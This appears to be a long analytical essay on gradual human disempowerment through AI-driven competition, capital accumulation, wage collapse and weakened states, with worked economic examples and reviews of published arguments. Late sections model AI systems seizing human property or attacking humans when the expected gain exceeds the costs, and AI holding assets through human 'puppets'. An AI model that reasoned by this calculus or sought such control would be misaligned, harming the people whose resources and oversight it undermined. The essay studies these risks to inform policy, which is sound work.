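Non-human pressure can arise even if no AI system aims to get more than its share. Suppose 1,024 firms choose their business plans at random, and after some years only the fastest-growing firm survives. Its plan is the best of 1,024 for growth, which amounts to 10 bits of optimisation, even though none of the firms was aiming for growth. The economist Armen Alchian similarly argued in 1950 that competition would select profitable firms even if their managers acted at random.

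What survives may be bad for everyone involved. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each making $1,000 a month before any losses from pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they would lose all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month and stops a farm's pollution. If every farm uses one, each makes $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all follow it, they end up with nothing, which none of them wanted.

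Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to the distant future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds running on computers that could copy themselves and compete for work. Minds that spent time on play, art or conversation might lose out to minds that worked without a break, until nothing of value to us remained. A mind that did mathematics for pleasure would be at the same disadvantage, unless this also helped it earn a living. Bostrom presented this outcome as a possibility and thought preventing it might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

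Selection can also be very slow. Suppose a thousand firms start at the same size, and 999 of them grow by 9% a year because they spend some of their profits on things people enjoy. The other spends nothing on them and grows by 10%. It would take about 750 years to become as large as all the others together. If the growth rates were 90% and 100%, it would take about 135 years. If AI made everything grow much faster, people would have less time to notice the problem and agree on rules to stop it.

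### Whether firms and markets are already non-human

Kulveit and colleagues build their case for gradual disempowerment on six claims, which explain why competition has not already had these effects:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems useful in two ways, by steering them and by being needed.
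3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources, and perhaps not even to keep themselves alive.

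The second claim is the most important. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all earn money by helping to supply it. Those workers spend their wages on things that other people make. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, has stayed around 60% for over a century. The economy therefore depends on people both as buyers and as workers, and governments depend on them for taxes and soldiers, among other things.

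These figures show that the economy needs people, but not that people are treated well because they are needed. Slave economies depended on human work and gave the people who did it almost nothing. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work or take their work elsewhere. Rich countries also support many people whose work nobody needs, such as retired people and the severely disabled, partly because other people care about them and vote. But most of the voters and taxpayers who provide this support are themselves needed, so we have not seen what happens when nobody is. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that the influence people have through their work is hard to recognise because we have never seen its absence.

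They apply the same reasoning to culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, a harmful idea could spread even if no people survived.

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that the runaway AI people fear resembles companies that ignore the harm they do to others. A company that maximises profit closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine. Its score is money, and it may neglect whatever does not affect its profits. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to influence government policy and culture. These companies needed living customers but still sold a product that slowly killed many of them.

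Even so, tobacco companies never came close to taking all the world's resources. Alexander suggests four reasons why competition has not destroyed everything people value. Sometimes resources are plentiful enough that competitors can be generous. Competition has physical limits, since even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep. Firms often have to please customers, and governments have to please voters. People also coordinate, for example by passing laws against pollution. AI workers would not need sleep, and AI-run firms that sold only to each other would not need to please human customers. Coordination might survive if people kept enough influence to enforce the rules.

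Today's markets are partly human. Firms optimise for profit, which is not itself a human need, but they have to make most of it by selling things that people want, using people's work. If AI removed that dependence on people, the same firms could become much less human while still maximising profit.

Barak is more optimistic, replying that an economy optimises only what humans decide is valuable. There is a strong case for this. A mine may sell copper to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre, but somebody expects a person to pay for something at the end of the chain. If people stopped wanting anything that used the chips, the mine would eventually lose a customer. Replacing every worker in the chain with a machine would not change this, as long as people still had money and did the final buying.

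Barak's reply no longer holds if the final buyers are autonomous AI owners rather than people. An autonomous AI owner is an AI system, or a firm run by one, that holds and reinvests assets with no human entitled to the proceeds or able to redirect them. Suppose one such firm mines copper and sells it to another, which uses it to build computers and rents them to the first to plan more mines. Because each provides the other's income, both could grow for centuries without any person deciding that copper or computers were valuable.

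Even when people do all the buying, they may not get everything they value. Alexander's fish farmers have human customers who pay for fish, but nobody pays for a clean lake. AI could also influence what people value. A system that persuaded everyone to want more data centres would fit Barak's description of the economy, but we might doubt that the decision was really theirs.

### Whether AI with human goals could survive competition

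Suppose engineers learn to give AI human goals, and loyal AI managers take over all thousand fish farms. The result depends heavily on whose goals the managers share. A manager that serves only its own farmer will switch off the filter, because this saves him $300 and costs him $1. A manager that cares about all the farmers equally will leave it on, because switching it off would cost them $1,000 in total. Companies have a reason to sell the first kind, since each farmer would rather buy a manager that puts him first. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues warn that a society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system follows its goals.

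Loyal managers might still save the lake by making a deal. If all thousand farms sign a binding agreement to use filters, each farmer makes $700 a month instead of nothing. Even if inspections cost $50 per farm, every farmer is much better off. Superintelligent managers might be far better than people at writing such agreements and catching cheaters. But the agreement would also have to bind newcomers and managers with non-human goals, who could otherwise make more money than everyone else and buy up the lake.

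AI that serves people might not need a deal if it could compete equally well. In 2019 the American AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that AI working for people could copy whatever an AI system with alien goals does to gain influence. The AI working for people could build the same factories and reinvest just as much, then use the proceeds for people later.

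People have to eat in the meantime, but this may be a small handicap. Imagine two AI firms that each start with 100 units of capital and earn 10% a year. One has non-human goals and reinvests everything. The other spends 1 unit a year on feeding and housing a fixed number of people. Its capital falls behind but never drops below 90% of its rival's, because 1 unit soon becomes a trivial expense.

If the second firm instead spends 1% of its capital on people every year, it grows by 9% a year while its rival grows by 10%. It will have half as much capital as its rival after about 76 years, and only 1% as much after about 500. Competition therefore threatens human wants that level off, such as food, much less than wants that grow with wealth. A firm could keep a fixed number of mathematicians cheaply, but a programme of human mathematics that kept expanding with its wealth would permanently slow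 its growth.

This calculation assumes that the cost of keeping people alive stays fixed. If AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, that cost could grow as fast as the firm. The calculation also assumes that the rival cannot take what the other firm owns.

Protecting resources from seizure can itself become a competition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states compete to protect themselves rather than to dominate. They expect AI to turn capital into labour, so that a country's power comes to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. A government that wants to use its compute for medicine and mathematics, and whose AI faithfully shares this aim, could then still use most of that compute for defence because it fears its neighbours.

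Governments have funded science out of fear on a scale they rarely match out of curiosity. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of US GDP, about 500 times the share that the NSF's mathematics division receives today. They think states may deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt. That might prevent any one state from dominating, but each would still have a reason to keep as much of its compute as possible for defence.

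## Whether human owners would keep their share of a growing economy

Suppose courts enforce every property right, so that no AI system can take what a human owns. Even under this generous assumption, humans could lose most of their share of the world's resources without anyone breaking the law. That would happen if wages became a negligible source of income and non-human owners built up capital faster than humans did.

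### How income could move from workers to owners

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to explain why wages might stop mattering. The economy in their model produces output, *Y*, from physical capital, *K*, and cognitive work, *S*. Physical capital includes computers and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. Cognitive work directs what all this equipment does. One version of the formula is:

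*Y* = (*αK*^*θ* + (1 − *α*)*S*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital, and *θ* describes how well capital and cognitive work can replace each other. The economists assume that *θ* is below zero, so neither is much use alone. For example, building something takes both robots and instructions for them.

Cognitive work can come from humans, *H*, or from AI:

*S* = (*βH*^*ω* + (1 − *β*)AI^*ω*)^(1/*ω*)

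Here *β* is the weight on human work, and *ω* describes how well AI can replace people. If *ω* is below zero, AI is a tool that needs a person to use it. If *ω* is between 0 and 1, AI can do all the essential work by itself.

If people and AI each earn what they add to output, people receive this fraction of all payments for cognitive work:

*βH*^*ω* / (*βH*^*ω* + (1 − *β*)AI^*ω*)

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and AI does 100 times as much cognitive work as people. If *ω* is −1, people receive 99% of the payments, because they are the scarce part of a process that needs both. If *ω* is 0.5, they receive 9%. If AI does 10,000 times as much, these shares become 99.99% and 1%. More AI can therefore raise or lower workers' share of income, depending on whether anything essential still requires a person.

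Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI can do only some essential tasks. Workers would move into the rest, and their pay would rise as everything else became cheap, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Wages would therefore remain a large part of income until AI could do every essential task.

After that, income would go to the owners of machines. With *α* at 0.5 and *θ* at −1, owners of physical capital receive *S*/(*K* + *S*) of all output. If *S* is nine times as large as *K*, they get 90%, and the other 10% pays for cognitive work. Growiec and colleagues expect capital's share to approach 100%, because a company can copy AI software onto every available computer, while somebody has to build each new computer or robot. This requires cognitive work to keep growing faster than hardware. Elsewhere they assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which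 would keep capital's share constant and leave some of the income to the owners of AI software. In both cases, human workers' part of the payments for cognitive work shrinks towards nothing.

The last part of the model concerns who the owners are. Before taxes and benefits, the total income of humans is:

(1 − *ζ*ₖ)*rK* + *wH* + (1 − *ζ*ₐ)*p*AI

In this formula, *r* is what a unit of capital earns, *w* is the wage, and *p* is the price of AI services. *ζ*ₖ and *ζ*ₐ are the fractions of capital and AI that belong to outsiders, who may be foreigners in the case of a single country and are autonomous AI owners in the case of humanity as a whole. When wages are negligible, humans receive everything that capital earns if *ζ*ₖ is 0, but only 1% of it if *ζ*ₖ is 0.99.

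Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI could come to hold assets if companies trying to keep up with competitors gave it authority, if the law made it a legal person, or if it acted through human "puppets". If it respected human property, the human and AI economies could then grow side by side, with the human one becoming an ever smaller part of the whole. Inequality among humans might even decline as their share shrank, because they would all be living in the slower-growing part of the economy.

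### What people could still earn by working

Wages need not be tiny even if labour's share of income is. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do any kind of work given enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when more of that work is done or its price soars. Possible examples are producing energy, producing food and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning growth can continue without more of it. His examples include literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

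Restrepo finds that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) summarizes his argument as saying that much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace. By his definitions, proofs that engineers need would be bottleneck work, while mathematics that people do for pleasure would be supplementary. Human mathematicians might keep their jobs because compute would be more valuable in other uses.

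Their pay would have a ceiling, however. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skills, output is:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *CH*)

*Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is the number of workers, *A* is the output of one unit of compute, and *C* is the compute needed to replace one worker at the task where this takes the most compute. Each worker adds as much as *C* units of compute, so she earns *AC*. This wage stays the same when *Q* grows, because employers would replace her with compute if it rose. People who do supplementary work earn less, since otherwise their work would be worth automating.

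The labour share in this case is *CH*/(*Q* + *CH*). If computers supply as much computing power as human workers, it is 50%, and if they supply 99 times as much, it is 1%. Restrepo roughly estimates that all the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations a second, and he gives a range of 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. At the upper figure, eight billion brains provide 8 × 10^27, still far more than the computers. But he cites an estimate that compute could reach 10^54 in the long run, which would make the labour share less than one part in 10^26.

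Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than they were before AI could do everything. A mathematician could therefore live better than today even if workers' share of output became too small to measure. She might still find it hard to buy land, because her wage would stay fixed while the incomes of the compute owners bidding against her kept growing.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines how people might keep a larger role. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that some physical tasks that are easy for small children are hard for machines. If even one essential physical task could never be automated, the economy would still need human labour however much compute it had. If compute is limited, the same could be true of a task that was possible but extremely expensive to automate. But the paper assumes that such tasks exist. Superintelligence would be better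 at engineering than people are, and somebody would have a strong reason to use it to automate the last task holding back the rest of the economy.

### Who would own the machines

If wages are a negligible part of income, what people own will decide how rich they are relative to each other. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies this idea to the French economist Thomas Piketty's theory that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated tools, the return on tools fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this correction, and inequality would then tend to grow as Piketty argued.

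People would enter this world with very unequal holdings. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which doesn't help build computers or robots. The fastest-growing AI companies often stay private for years, and during that time only their staff and large investors can buy shares.

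Countries would diverge too. For decades, poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones because they could import equipment and put underused workers to better use. They would lose this advantage if nobody needed the workers. Oil and minerals would not make up for the loss soon, since natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of full automation, or to their heirs, and within this group to those who saved the most and invested for the long run. One spendthrift heir could ruin a family permanently, because his children could not earn the fortune back by working. Families would therefore have a reason to use trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money quickly. If an AI managed such a trust under instructions to keep reinvesting, the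 trust would be close to an autonomous AI owner. Its human beneficiaries might be unable to redirect any of its money for centuries.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the essay jumps too quickly to an extreme case. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income from 30% to 70%. For the share to reach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly at everything or capital must keep growing forever. Capital will keep growing only if its return stays above what savers demand, perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation, however much capital there already is. Scarce land could push the return below this level. So could fast progress, because owners would have to spend more on replacing obsolete machines.

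Diminishing returns to capital are a good objection to the claim that labour's share must go to zero, but they are less reassuring for human owners as a group. Suppose the return on capital fell to 2% and human savers stopped investing because they demanded 3%. An AI that owned capital and had no wish to consume would keep investing at 2%. The British economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people in a society could end up with all the capital. Diminishing returns would slow the growth of the economy, but the most patient owner's share would still rise.

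Critics also dispute whether the owners would be human. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law remains stable. He also points out that people found valuable new work after most farm jobs disappeared. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems would probably come to own the capital themselves, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital that no index fund covered, and AI systems would know about them before human investors did. Humans could then fall behind even if they saved as much as the AI systems.

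### How an owner with 1% could overtake everyone else

If all capital earns the same return, owners who save more of that return will hold a growing share of the total. Suppose autonomous AI owners hold 1% of the world's capital, humans hold the other 99%, and all capital earns 20% a year. If the AI owners reinvest everything, their capital grows by 20% a year. If humans consume a quarter of their return, theirs grows by 15%.

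Humans start with 99 times as much, and every year the ratio falls by a factor of 1.20/1.15. The two holdings are equal after:

ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.15) = 4.595/0.04256 ≈ 108 years

| Years | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start | Human share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 1,080 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 58% |
| 108 | 3.6 million | 50% |
| 150 | 1.3 billion | 14% |
| 200 | 1.4 trillion | 2% |

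This would be relative disempowerment. By year 108, humans would be consuming about 3.6 million times as much as at the start, and they could pay for almost any amount of human mathematics. Nobody would have taken anything from them, but they would hold only half of the capital, and a century later they would hold very little.

When the AI owners would catch up depends heavily on the assumptions. If humans earned only 15% a year because AI systems found the best investments first, and consumed a quarter of those earnings, their capital would grow by 11.25% a year and the AI owners would catch up after 61 years. If humans earned 20% and consumed only a twentieth of their earnings, catching up would take about 550 years.

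The initial division of ownership matters most. If humans hold title to every AI system and everything it earns, the AI owners' 1% does not exist, and humans keep 100% of capital whatever the growth rates are. Full ownership would not guarantee effective control, though, because humans might still approve plans they could not judge, as Aghion and Tirole's owner does.

The growth in the example could not last. The world uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 8,700 times as much. If energy use rose in step with capital, the economy would need all of that sunlight after about 64 years. By year 108 it would need some 800 times as much as reaches Earth, and by about year 193 the whole output of the Sun. Better technology could get more value out of each unit of energy, but that value would have to rise by an enormous factor for the growth to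 continue on Earth alone.

If growth stopped after 64 years, humans would still hold about 87% of the capital. Their share might then stay constant, because AI owners could no longer expand by building new things, only by buying what humans already had. A human family that sold land to pay for its living expenses would lose it for good, since an AI owner with no living expenses would never have to sell. Physical limits could therefore protect the human share as long as humans lived on their income without selling their assets.

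### Which investors markets favour

Who ends up rich depends on risk as well as saving. Suppose an investment succeeds 60% of the time. A success doubles the money staked, and a failure loses it all. Someone who stakes half of her wealth each year gains 10% a year on average. But after a typical run of 100 years, with 60 successes and 40 failures, she has only about 3% of what she started with, because each failure halves her wealth and each success multiplies it by only 1.5. Someone who stakes 20% each year gains only 4% a year on average, but after the same run he has about 7.5 times what he started with.

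Staking 20% gives the highest long-run growth here. The general method for finding the best stake, called the Kelly rule, is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning almost everything eventually.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out much of the theory behind this. In 1992 they found that among investors who save at the same rate, the market favours those who have accurate beliefs and invest as if they were maximising the logarithm of their wealth. It can therefore drive out rational investors who are more cautious. In 2006 they studied investors who choose how much to save and can insure against every risk. They found that if the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, survival depends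 on patience and accurate beliefs rather than attitudes to risk. An impatient investor can survive only if she predicts better than the patient ones.

AI owners could easily have both advantages, since they would not get old and would probably forecast better than people. Human owners could hire AI advisers to improve their forecasts, but advice would not make them patient, because they want to use some of their wealth while they are alive. The selection process does not reward owners for having good uses for their money. A fund that saved everything only to save more would grow faster than one that paid for hospitals or mathematicians.

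### Whether humans could copy the winning strategy

Human owners might avoid all this by doing whatever the AI owners do. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) begins with the same split as the calculation above, in which unaligned AI (AI with goals that people do not share) controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Christiano credits the AI researcher Jessica Taylor with a symmetry argument. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then all hundred players should expect to end up with the same amount, and humans as a whole should expect to keep 99%.

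The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. In Christiano's version, a group of humans that copies the strategy of an AI with similar resources captures a similar amount of influence over the long-run future. This influence is "flexible", meaning that people can decide later how to use it. In the calculation, the strategy is to reinvest everything, and humans who did so would keep 99% of capital forever.

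They would also have to consume at least a little to live. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but he regards this as a one-time advantage for unaligned AI that does not change the basic dynamics. A variation on the calculation shows why. Suppose a tenth of human capital belongs to people who save practically everything, and the rest belongs to people who consume a quarter of their return. The savers start with 9.9% of the world's capital and the AI owners with 1%. Both groups' capital grows at the same rate, and faster than everyone else's, so in the long run the savers hold about 91% of all capital and the AI owners about 9%.

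Most of the world would therefore still belong to humans, but to very few of them, as Trammell and Patel predict. This would satisfy premise 4 of the abundance argument if one of these savers loved mathematics and was willing to spend a little on it. Everybody else would have almost no say over how most of the world's resources were used.

Copying a strategy also requires AI that works for its owner. In the discussion below the post, Christiano says he is particularly concerned about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even if engineers knew how to build AI that served people, many owners might not bother to use it, and each of them would transfer some capital from humans to AIs. If a quarter of human capital changed hands at the start, AIs would own about 26% of all capital and would match the human share after 25 years instead of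 108.

In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai raises the problem that some strategies may be too subtle for people to understand. An AI that defers to its owner when she is mistaken would then do worse than a rival with no owner to consult, while an AI that overrides her would leave her with less control. Christiano answers that the owner can give a broad instruction, such as to make money while keeping her in control of the company and its profits. The AI could then make clever investments she would never have thought of. She would still need some way to tell whether she remained in control, and Christiano acknowledges that she may be unable to tell directly.

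Humans also could not safely copy some strategies. For example, a machine could profit from an industry that poisoned the air because it does not breathe. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore much more convincing for investment than for a conflict over the conditions that people need to live.

### What redistribution would secure

If most capital ended up with a few people or with machines, governments could try to share the gains. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for doing this, assuming that AI stays aligned with human interests and does not seize control. The table shows what each proposal would give ordinary people.

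| Remedy | What people would receive | What people could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment | What to spend it on |
| Universal basic capital | Income from a stake in companies | How companies behave, if the stake carries votes |
| Tax on compute and robots, paid out in cash | Income that can grow with the hardware | What to spend it on, and the tax rate if they can vote |
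| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out in cash | Income that may become small | The same |
| Tradable permits to build compute and robots | A dividend from selling the permits | How much hardware exists, if they can vote on the cap |

Basic income is the simplest proposal, but its success depends on where the money comes from and how fast the payment rises. A payment that stayed at $1,000 a month while the economy grew a thousandfold would become a trivial part of it. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking the payment to income from capital and funding it with a tax on capital. They warn that capital owners would have reason to lobby for slower increases.

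Universal basic capital needs no rule linking payments to economic growth, because a fixed stake in companies automatically pays more as their profits grow. In one version, large companies give part of their shares to a public fund, in which everyone has an equal claim. Nobody may sell or accumulate these claims, since ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. This protects people's income, but they cannot cash in their stake as a pensioner with an index fund can. If they also cannot vote, they have very little control.

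Trammell and Patel argue that redistributing capital itself is the only way to keep "real power" widely distributed. A state that owned all the capital could provide everyone with an income by sending them cheques, but every citizen would then depend on whoever ran the state.

How much a tax raises also depends on what it taxes. A tax on the use of AI software could raise a lot at first, because few companies own the best models. Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to become irrelevant in the long run if hardware takes nearly all the income, although this assumes that hardware remains the bottleneck. Land and energy are easier to tax, since nobody can move land abroad and meters already record electricity use. But a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn, currently about 5% of income.

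Taxes on consumption work well while people do the consuming, and they don't discourage investment. But an autonomous AI owner that reinvested everything could grow from 1% of the economy to 98% without ever paying them.

A tax on capital would reach such an owner, but it would protect the human share only if people saved enough of the proceeds. If the earlier calculation includes a 25% tax on all returns, paid to humans as a basic income, the AI owners' capital grows by 15% a year. If humans save three-quarters of their whole income, including the payments, their capital grows slightly faster than this and their share does not fall. If they spend all of the payments and save three-quarters of their other income, they can consume a great deal more, but their capital grows by only 11.25% a year. The AI owners' capital then equals theirs after about 139 years, three decades later than without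 the tax.

A government could reach the same result by requiring large owners to spend a minimum amount each year. American law already requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets annually, and Trammell and Patel suggest a spending minimum for individuals too. If an autonomous AI owner earned 20% on its assets and had to spend 5% of them, its assets would grow by only 15%. The rule would need a strict definition of spending, because an owner could otherwise count buying more computers for research as spending.

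Permits are the only remedy in the table that limits the machines directly. Larsen and colleagues, whose plan Growiec and colleagues discuss, want countries to cap the production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidders and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The cap would let people set a total, as the committee with a compute budget can, but the highest bidders would choose what the machines did within it.

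Owners can respond to any tax on capital by investing somewhere else. If two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, investors can send all their new investment to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at a return of 5% a year, and within a year at a return of 100%. Countries can try to punish a tax haven today because its economy is usually small. If robots could build factories anywhere, the haven might soon have a larger economy and a stronger army than the countries trying to punish it.

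## Whether states and law would protect human claims

Human owners could keep their share of a growing economy only if somebody enforced their ownership. If a company run by AI stopped paying a shareholder her dividends, she could sue it and win, but the court would rely on officials and, in the last resort, the police to collect the money. In a world run by superintelligence, those officials and police might all be machines, and they would need some reason to enforce the ruling.

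### Why governments gave people rights

Governments may respect people's rights mainly because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues take this idea from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their subjects because they needed workers, taxes and soldiers. A ruler who wanted a large and willing army had a reason to offer ordinary people schooling and votes. Most people also pay taxes and obey the law voluntarily, which saves the state a lot of money, and they can threaten to stop.

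New technology can change how many people a ruler needs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held most of the power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality then fell.

AI could let a ruler govern with almost no human help. A government could tax AI companies instead of workers, and use machines as clerks, police and soldiers. Replacing the soldiers would be the most dangerous step, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on supporters who might desert them. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would not face that risk.

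Suppose an order to attack a crowd has to pass through ten officers, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The order gets through only about 11% of the time. If ten copies of one AI system replace the officers, and all make the same decision with the same 20% chance of refusing, it gets through 80% of the time. This uniformity could also protect people, because every copy would refuse an unlawful order if engineers had trained the system to do so and nobody could retrain it.

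Bargaining power only partly explains who gets rights. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they could vote in national elections in 1971. Animals can't bargain at all, yet Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries have since passed stronger ones, because voters care about animals. But this sympathy protects animals mostly where people give up little, and people still kill more than 70 billion chickens a year for meat.

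### What oil-rich countries can tell us

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is what happens when powerful organisations get their income from AI and no longer gain anything by investing in people. They compare it to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A rentier state is one that lives mainly on income from such resources instead of taxes on its people.

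Suppose each $1 that a selfish government spends on a school leads the pupils to produce an extra $5 of output later. If the tax rate is 30%, the government gets back $1.50, so it builds the school. If AI makes the pupils' work nearly worthless and they produce only an extra 10 cents, the government gets back 3 cents and would do better to spend the dollar on a data centre. Parents might still want their children to have a human teacher, but nobody powerful would profit from paying one.

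Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries over the years 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were much more likely to have authoritarian governments, even after he allowed for income and several other factors. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. In a 2012 book he reported that autocrats were 50% more likely to rule countries with a lot of oil than countries without it.

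Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because bad government may keep a country from developing other industries and so leave it dependent on oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following 168 countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no sign of this, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

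Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 with an analysis of the same data. They found that oil did make it harder for autocracies to become democracies, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once governments took over the oil industry, they could spend that money on staying in power. If this explanation is right, the political effects of AI will depend heavily on who receives the income from it and, if a government does, on whether that government is already democratic.

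The second condition has some further support. In a 2019 study cited by Drago and Laine, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has since saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each citizen.

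Autocracies have also used similar wealth in different ways. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine use, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan had reason to fear one because he spent his first years in power fighting an armed rebellion.

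This explanation fits Tilly's account but gives little reason for optimism about AI. Oman's people got hospitals partly because some of them could threaten the government. Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments find dissidents early, and cheap armed drones to defeat any uprising. An autocrat who no longer feared his people could also take back what he had given them.

Oil-rich states still depend on people in ways that a state run by AI might not. They need human soldiers and officials, and their rulers know that the oil may run out. Norway is an oil-rich democracy, but it still needs its citizens' work, since about 70% of its government revenue comes from sources other than oil. Autocrats have often used oil money to pay a loyal elite. If superintelligence did the elite's work too, even belonging to that elite might not protect a person for long.

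Norway's success suggests that people should build strong institutions before the new wealth arrives. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to share out AI's wealth could weaken those institutions. A government that taxes its citizens has to worry about keeping them productive and cooperative. If it mainly hands them money from AI companies, it has much less reason to worry about that, while they depend on it for income.

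### Why AI systems might leave human property alone

AI systems might have their own reasons to respect human property. In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", the American economist Robin Hanson thinks that if we had to move to another country, we would care less about whether its people shared our values than about whether its laws protected us from robbery. He suggests judging future robots the same way. If robots use the same property law with humans as they use among themselves, a robot that robs a human weakens a law that protects every robot.

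In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems with goals that conflict with ours should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. Under present law, people can switch off such a system, retrain it or take everything it produces, so it has little to gain from peace. With these rights, it could trade with humans, and each side would lose future profits if it attacked the other.

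For example, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a conflict with humans, and winning would be worth 100 units to it. Losing would leave it with nothing, so an attack is worth 50 units on average. If the AI can't own anything, it gains nothing from peace, so it attacks. If it has rights and earns 10 units a year, five years of peace are worth as much to it as an attack, and a longer peace is worth more.

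Both arguments need it to be costly for AI systems to exclude humans from the law. We can write the condition as an inequality. AI systems lose by seizing human property if:

*pS* < *C* + *T* + *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the seizure succeeds, and *S* is what the property is worth to them. On the other side, *C* is the loss from the conflict, *T* is the value of the trade with humans that they would give up, and *L* is the damage to the law they use among themselves.

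While humans and AI systems have similar power, the losses from conflict and lost trade may be enough to keep the peace. If human property is worth 50 units and an attempt to seize it would succeed half the time, the AI systems can expect to gain 25 units. If they would lose 20 units in the conflict and 10 in trade, they should leave humans alone, even if they don't care about the law.

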